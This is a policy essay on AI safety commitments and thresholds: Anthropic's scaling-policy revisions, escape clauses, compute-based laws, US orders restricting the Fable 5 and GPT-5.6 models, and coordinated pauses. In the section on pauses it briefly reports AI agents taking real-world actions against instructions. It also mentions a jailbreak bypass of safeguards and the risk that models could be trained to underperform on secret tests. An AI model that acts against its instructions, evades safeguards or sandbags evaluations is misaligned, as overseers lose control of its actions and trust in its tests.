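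This agreement lasts only if both people can also agree on whether the capability has appeared. Nobody can run the most direct test, which would have volunteers build and release a weapon. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably harmless, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggested acting when tests show the capability is near, without waiting for proof it is present.

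### The threshold for automated AI research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes a threshold for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic worries that such models could speed up progress so much that every other danger would arrive very quickly.

The indicator is how much AI contributes to Anthropic's own research, and a model can cross the threshold in either of two ways. It could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Or Anthropic could observe or expect progress twice as fast as both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained without much help from AI, with automation as a plausible cause. If models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the rate would mean two years'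 progress in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Writing more code is not enough to cross this threshold. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. But doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double a company's rate of progress, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power.

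In response, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic tests of how its models behave, and published risk reports with outside review. It does not promise to pause. It also describes much stronger protection, enough to stop teams backed by the most powerful states, but only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic has little need for a formal override. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. The board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, and a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. American stock exchanges, by contrast, need a regulator's approval to change their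 circuit breaker, which halts trading when the S&P 500, a public index, falls by a set percentage.

### From the promise to pause to the safeguards of 2025

In September 2023 Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training when safety procedures fall behind.

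The first big revision, in October 2024, gave Anthropic more room for judgement. Under the 2023 rules, a model able to copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it no longer thought the level of capability first chosen called for those safeguards. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required itself to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold.

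That requirement led Anthropic to apply its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It could no longer argue convincingly that its models would give little help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, although it had not shown that they would give much help. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

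Nine months later, Anthropic was still unsure whether its models were dangerous. According to its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), the models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and a large laboratory trial had not settled the question. Such studies take so long that a more powerful model is usually available before they end. If the 2023 promise had required proof of danger, the company might still have been waiting to act.

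The same month, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to achieve. A revision dated 14 May 2025 excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the standard, where the earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) calls this change minor in its log of the policy's versions. The timing suggests that the company may have cut the requirement to what it could meet by the deadline. Karnofsky has since written that stopping technically skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

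### What version 3 changed

By early 2026 the thresholds for AI research were causing similar difficulty. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

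Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself on its first page as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

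The reason Anthropic gives in the policy itself is a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In the announcement, it added that capability tests were more ambiguous than it had expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that it could not reach the highest levels of security alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found protection against the most capable states was not currently possible.

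Version 3.0 dropped the general promise to pause, as PC Gamer reported, but kept some narrower promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
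| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Try to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These clauses require Anthropic to delay only when it has good evidence about its competitors. Such evidence is hard to get, and when it is unclear, Anthropic does not have to delay. The rule that led to the 2025 safeguards instead required Anthropic to act when it could not show that a model was safe. Anthropic does not describe the change this way, but it follows from the wording.

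The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report on its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that other companies already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. These new duties are close to Charles Goodhart's act-or-explain proposal for bank regulators.

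Anthropic has met some of these goals. In October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways past its own safeguards, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). This is some evidence that setting public goals helps get work done. But the company had chosen a target it was moderately confident of reaching, so it is little evidence of whether the company would accept a large sacrifice to meet a goal.

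Anthropic has also kept changing its thresholds. In February, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team. By July, a model had to be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic says the new wording matches the danger more closely. The new threshold also looks harder to reach, although the two versions are too different for a firm comparison.

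### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and clauses about rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. As Karnofsky described them in September 2024, OpenAI's was the most mechanical. It rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. The company could deploy a model only if it was rated medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it was rated high or below.

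Google DeepMind also set capability thresholds but decided case by case which safeguards each one required. If a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or add other measures such as more precise tests. Because it could add measures instead of pausing, its promise to stop was considerably weaker than OpenAI's. Both companies described their frameworks as unfinished, so these details describe the 2024 versions.

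In 2023, METR suggested that companies include an escape clause in their commitments in case cautious developers slowed down while others rushed ahead. A company could continue development if it judged the risk from others unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including pressing hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own development was no longer safe. Karnofsky's 2024 paper offered a much looser version, in which a company could stop keeping its commitments if someone who did not keep them was close to building a more capable model.

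The difference matters because, in Flood and Isard's theory, an escape clause works only if the policymaker suffers some penalty for using it. METR's clause carried a penalty, since few chief executives would want to announce that their product was dangerous, but Karnofsky's shorter version carried none.

### Reasonable revision or broken promise

Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on version 3, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the original policy was a first draft with design faults and that people should judge each change on its merits. He says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that the company is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to its commitments.

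He says that a voluntary pause was never a main goal, and that he wanted the commitments to push companies to build safeguards, produce practices that governments could later require by law, and help people agree about the risks. His earlier writing supports much of this. The 2024 paper calls voluntary commitments unlikely to keep risks low by themselves and presents regulation as the eventual aim. But its opening definition also includes a promise to delay development if needed, and an exception for competitors appears only much later in the paper.

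The policy achieved some of what Karnofsky wanted. He thinks that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. Many departments had to cooperate, and a public requirement gave them a reason to. He describes the effect on security as mixed, because work on protecting model weights may have displaced less glamorous improvements.

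Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next, higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to meet the security requirements by then without stopping development, perhaps for years. He also thought the prospect of having to stop was distorting the company's judgement, because it created enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold. He felt that pressure himself, though he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable decisions.

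Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that this was a broken promise. He said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. He had warned for years that Anthropic could not protect its models from state-backed hackers and would change the requirement before having to meet it. He argued that if the company had meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that.

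Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic whose earlier comments Habryka had quoted, replied that he had been describing what the policy required at the time. He said the policy had made clear when the company would pause, and that changing it later was a separate matter. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them all.

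Habryka has the stronger argument here. People ask about a commitment because they want to know what someone will do, and an answer that covers only the current wording does not help them much. But this does not mean Anthropic should have kept the promise. If Karnofsky is right that pausing alone would have achieved little, the mistake was to promise a pause so confidently in 2023.

Anthropic also changed the policy without using an escape clause. Karnofsky considered keeping the old rules until the company needed the exception. He expected that invoking it would alarm nobody, because the evidence of danger would still be ambiguous, and that other companies would learn they could drop such commitments as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. He may be right, but revising the policy early also let Anthropic avoid the public admission that METR's clause would have required. The link between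 this case and the theory of escape clauses is an inference.

### Whether companies have already crossed earlier lines

Some critics argue for retroactive if-then commitments. They suggest that a careful person in 2020 would have promised to pause development if AI systems showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share their developers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close, so the critics want companies to act as if they had made that promise and stop development until safety researchers have agreed on the right precautions and companies have put them in place.

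The argument is useful because people who can move a threshold tend to do so as they approach it. But nobody made this promise in 2020, and critics who choose the threshold today already know which ones models have crossed. A careful author in 2020 might also have exempted models too weak to do much damage. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its self-copying threshold in 2024, saying the capability was less dangerous at that level than it had thought.

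So the retroactive test does not by itself justify an immediate pause. It would be more convincing if critics used only thresholds that companies had published, and checked each later change against the company's stated reason for it.

### Whether this is time inconsistency

As in the flood plain example, people acted on an expectation, in this case that Anthropic would keep its promise. Habryka describes conversations with people who favoured racing to beat China and assumed that China could not steal the models, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. He also estimates that around 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety moved to conditional commitments and the tests they depend on. Karnofsky disputes this, arguing that interest in such tests predated the commitments and had other purposes.

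Employees also relied on the company's promises. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose the company because of its responsible practices. This resembles the patent example, because a company can attract staff with a promise and keep much of their work after changing the promise. No one in the debate makes this comparison.

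But Anthropic's main temptation to continue was commercial, and it would have existed even if nobody had believed the company's promise. In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, the government has no reason to build levees until families move in. Their theory therefore explains only a small part of what happened.

Competition explains more, at least on Anthropic's account. Suppose continuing is worth 10 units to a company and causes harm it values at 30. With no rivals, it would pause. If rivals would cause most of the harm anyway, pausing might prevent only 5 units of harm, so the company would continue. It would not have changed its mind, and it could have foreseen the problem when it made the promise. In June 2026 Anthropic similarly argued that a pause by one company would mostly let others take the lead, and that a useful pause would need several leading developers to agree, though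 antitrust law may restrict such agreements.

Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all of them stopped. If he is right, promises that depend on everyone else's restraint will rarely take effect, and only a government could make all the companies stop.

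A company's own incentives might also tempt it to continue. Suppose it counts only 8 of the 30 units of harm, because most of the harm would fall on other people. It would then continue even without rivals, since 10 is more than 8. While rivals exist, outsiders can't tell this company from the first one. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead would distinguish the two, because the company could no longer cite competition as a reason to continue. That situation has not clearly arisen, so the promise remains untested.

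Unclear evidence is a third explanation, and it fits the record of 2025 and early 2026 well. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that acting would prevent 40 units of harm if it has. The expected benefit of acting is 12 units. Safeguards that impose a burden of 1 unit are worthwhile, but a pause that imposes a burden of 20 is not, so a company can reasonably adopt one and refuse the other on the same evidence. In both cases Anthropic took the less burdensome precaution while it was still unsure.

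The weakness is that the company estimates the probability itself. The expected benefit of a pause would be 22 at 55% and 18 at 45%, so a small shift in judgement determines whether the company spends 20 on one. Outsiders could hardly detect such a shift. Banks similarly delayed the triggers for intervention by recognising their losses slowly. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside review of a risk report, which helps, but reviewers must apply the same ambiguous tests.

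A waiting period for changes to the policy, like the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested for economic rules, would deal with some of this, though applying their idea to AI companies is an inference. If Anthropic had to wait even six months before loosening a threshold, it could still learn from experience but could not loosen a threshold that a model was about to cross. Revising the policy was already slow in practice, since Karnofsky first pushed for version 3 in February 2025, but outsiders could not count on that delay.

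### Pauses without a trigger

AI companies have since paused training without any threshold requiring it. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused training after their AI agents took real-world actions against instructions. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model had persisted in believing it was in a simulation. Both companies asked METR to help review the incidents.

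On 30 November Anthropic went further and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had made clear in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

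These decisions are evidence that a single company can pause despite competition. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading cannot show what a long pause would cost. Amodei still rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

The delay may also have achieved little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland wants a much longer pause, and his estimate relies on his own group's model, which he thinks slightly understates the delay's effect.

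Lifland sees more promise in another measure that Anthropic announced the same day. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid automation would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait is closer to an automatic trigger than anything in version 3 because it starts without anyone having to conclude that the model is dangerous, although Anthropic still decides which models count as significantly more capable.

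## Government thresholds and emergency orders for AI

AI companies can change their own thresholds but not those set by law. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that places extra duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold of training compute. Crossing one of these thresholds does not stop a company from releasing a model. In June 2026 the US government stopped a release without using any published threshold.

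### Thresholds in law

All three laws use the same indicator, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on, then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³ = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

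| Law | Training operations | Revenue condition | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the fullest duties | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year | From January 2027 |

In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Act then presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but that takes a separate decision.

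A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it is unusually capable or has very many users. It can change the threshold too, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The law therefore combines an automatic trigger with discretion to exempt models that the trigger wrongly covers and add those it wrongly leaves out.

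California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. But a company breaks the law if it ignores a promise that is still in its framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours.

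### Computing power as an indicator

Computing power is an attractive indicator, according to Tech Policy Press, because developers can measure it, know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and need expensive hardware to get it. Tests of dangerous capabilities have none of these advantages. Anthropic's biology tests, for example, gave no clear answer.

But computing power only partly determines what a model can do. If the developer in the example above used 17 trillion tokens instead of 16 trillion, the total would rise to 1.02 × 10²⁵ and cross the European threshold, with hardly any change in the model's abilities. A developer that wants to avoid the duties can stop training just below the threshold. It can also improve a finished model with further training that uses little computing power. California counts this later training towards the total, but training that adds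 very little to the total may still change the model a great deal.

Better training methods also make the thresholds less effective over time. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 6.7 × 10²⁵ next year, which is below the American thresholds, and 7.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below the European one as well. If budgets also grow, models that are no longer near the frontier will cross the thresholds too, so the rules would cover more of the harmless models while missing more of the dangerous ones.

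The old circuit breakers went out of date in a similar way, but the exchanges could correct them by looking up the level of the Dow. Regulators would have to estimate the efficiency of AI training, and that is harder because developers keep many of their methods secret.

Tech Policy Press proposes keeping a computing-power threshold as a first screen and adding capability tests, checks for important changes after training, incident reports and a power to update the criteria. This seems right for duties such as testing and reporting, where a false alarm creates some paperwork for a company. But computing power would be a poor basis for withdrawing a model, because a dangerous model and a safe one can be trained with the same amount of it.

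### Two American interventions

The United States has no federal threshold of this kind. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the American arrangement as a de facto licensing system, in which developers of the most advanced models need the government's approval even though no law requires it.

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. The order specified that nothing in this part authorised mandatory licensing.

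Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off the government's response.

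On Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic cut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly.

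The order probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under the act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs an export licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, but a ban covering every foreigner in the world was new.

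The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government's second intervention came before OpenAI released GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month and expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer. On 26 June it released the model to only about 20 approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had judged that the model's hacking abilities fell short of the "critical" threshold in its own framework, so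 the government's restriction went further than the company's own rules required. The general release followed on 9 July, after what chief executive Sam Altman called "many changes", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6, and the executive order describes the whole programme as voluntary. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that OpenAI was under pressure to agree because it had seen the government switch off a model from its competitor Anthropic two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the political right, reached the same conclusion in June.

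They are right about June and July. It is harder to judge whether the label fits what came afterwards, because the government finished its framework in August and kept it secret. Companies can submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, under the framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework does not restrict open models after release, which leaves out many of the best Chinese models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the administration refused to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

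The export order did not strictly break the promise in the executive order. The executive order's ban on licensing covers only what that part of the order authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Here, as in the dispute over Anthropic's own policy, people relied on the general impression a promise gave, but its exact wording left room to act otherwise.

### What speed gained and what it cost

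The government stopped Fable 5 three days after its release. No legislature could have acted that fast, nor could the European Commission if it had to hear a developer's objections first. If Amazon had found a way to use Fable for expert-level hacking, stopping it so quickly might have prevented serious attacks.

The published evidence suggests that it had not. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted its product back. It also reports that government researchers who examined the safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong. A false alarm is the likelier explanation, but this isn't certain because the government has not published its side.

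A short halt can be justified even if the alarm turns out to be false. Suppose a serious flaw would cause 10 units of harm a day, withdrawing the model would cause 3 units a day, and officials need five days to check a report. Halting the model during the check would cause 15 units of harm and prevent 50 if the flaw is serious, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a serious flaw is above 30%. Once the check finds no serious flaw, each further day offline causes 3 units of harm and prevents none. The case for acting within hours on weak evidence is therefore much stronger than the case for keeping the model offline for 18 days.

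Delaying a release is usually less disruptive than withdrawing a model, because no customers depend on the model yet. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. But the restriction on GPT-5.6 also kept the model from people who defend computer systems, which OpenAI objected to when it announced the limited release.

The larger loss was predictability, since other companies could not learn from the case what they had to avoid. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern. It argued that if every minor bypass justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the possibility of another shutdown also created uncertainty about Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

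A source told Axios, for *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), that the government might not have used export controls if it and industry had shared a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same things. Because the companies would benefit from a lenient scale, the government should test it on past cases before relying on it.

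Some secrecy may be justified, because developers who knew the government's test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and hackers might use published results to choose a model. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the threshold, the procedure and the grounds for appeal, as an examination board does.

A time limit like the SEC's, whose emergency orders last at most 10 business days, could be a further safeguard. Under that rule, the order against Anthropic would have lapsed on about 29 June, only a day before the government lifted it, but customers would have had a date and the government would have needed a reason to extend the order. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on AI models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn them.

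Whoever runs the tests also needs some independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Even if this changes no result, it makes it harder for outsiders to believe that a company passed or failed on technical grounds, especially if the company is already fighting the administration in court.

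### A trigger for several companies at once

An order against one company leaves its rivals free to continue. Some developers say they would stop if the others did. Lawfare quotes one leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary.

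A hypothetical example shows why verification matters. Three developers each lose 10 units by pausing. If all three pause, the lower risk is worth 20 to each, for a net gain of 10. If one secretly continues, it avoids that loss and still gains 15 from the others' restraint. If the others catch it, they resume and everyone's net gain is zero. Cheating therefore brings an average of 15 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of being caught, so pausing is better only if p is above one-third. Without inspection, each developer expects the others to cheat.

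American antitrust law is another obstacle, because an agreement to slow down is an agreement between competitors to produce less. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman held that safety work need not wait for a waiver. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

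Similar public statements do not normally prove an agreement, so the suit may well fail, but it could still make companies' lawyers more nervous about any private meeting. The subscribers' worry is also legitimate, because companies that agree to delay new models can save money and keep charging for old ones, and they could use safety as the excuse.

An earlier Lawfare article suggests ways to reduce the legal risk. Congress could create a safe harbour for safety work, perhaps copying the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Or the antitrust agencies could announce that they will judge such work under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits against harm to competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Guidance would be quicker than a law but would not bind private plaintiffs. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reports that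 the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has said he is open to "creative solutions" but also stressed cracking down on unlawful collaboration.

The stock exchanges' circuit breaker is already a joint trigger. To copy it, AI developers would need a shared test in place of the index and an outside body in place of the data processor. They would also need a condition for restarting, such as the set time after which exchanges resume trading, because otherwise a pause might last until one of them broke it.

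The heads of the leading companies disagree about what that outside body should be, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, starting with voluntary reviews. His proposal is the closest of the three to how the exchanges work. Altman proposes an international forum led by the United States that would use access to models and markets to get countries to comply. Only Altman's proposal directly targets developers abroad, which matters because a joint American pause would achieve much less if Chinese companies carried on.

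### Automatic support for workers displaced by AI

Governments could also set triggers based on AI's effects on jobs. In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, OpenAI proposed expanding unemployment benefits, cash assistance and wage insurance automatically when measures of job displacement crossed preset thresholds. The extra help would shrink as conditions improved. Wage insurance replaces part of the pay someone loses when they have to take a lower-paid job. If it covered half the loss, a worker who went from $1,000 a week to $700 would receive $150 a week.

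A trigger based on the national unemployment rate, the obvious indicator, would not have been met in late 2026. American unemployment was 4.0% in November. If the three-month average were also 4.0%, it would have to rise to 4.5% to meet the Sahm rule's condition, which means 850,000 more unemployed people in a labour force of 170 million. If 300,000 young people lost their jobs to AI and all of them kept looking for work, the rate would rise by less than 0.2 points. It would rise even less if some went back to college or took jobs in cafés.

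Such losses may already be happening. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A trigger set at a 15% gap would have started payments. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring in Canada, where youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. If the American gap also has other causes, the trigger would have been partly a false alarm.

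The choice of measure can determine whether a trigger starts support. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number employed. A trigger based on permanent hiring might have started support in France, while one based on employment would not have. Officials would also have to decide which occupations count as exposed, and every industry that wanted help would argue for including its own.

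Laid-off workers need money whatever caused their job loss. Governments could avoid much of the problem of identifying the cause by improving benefits that respond to each person's circumstances, such as unemployment insurance and wage insurance, without waiting for a national statistic to trigger aid. These benefits would still exclude young people looking for a first job, because American unemployment insurance requires a record of earnings. They would need a separate benefit, such as paid training, open to anyone who had searched for work for a set number of months.
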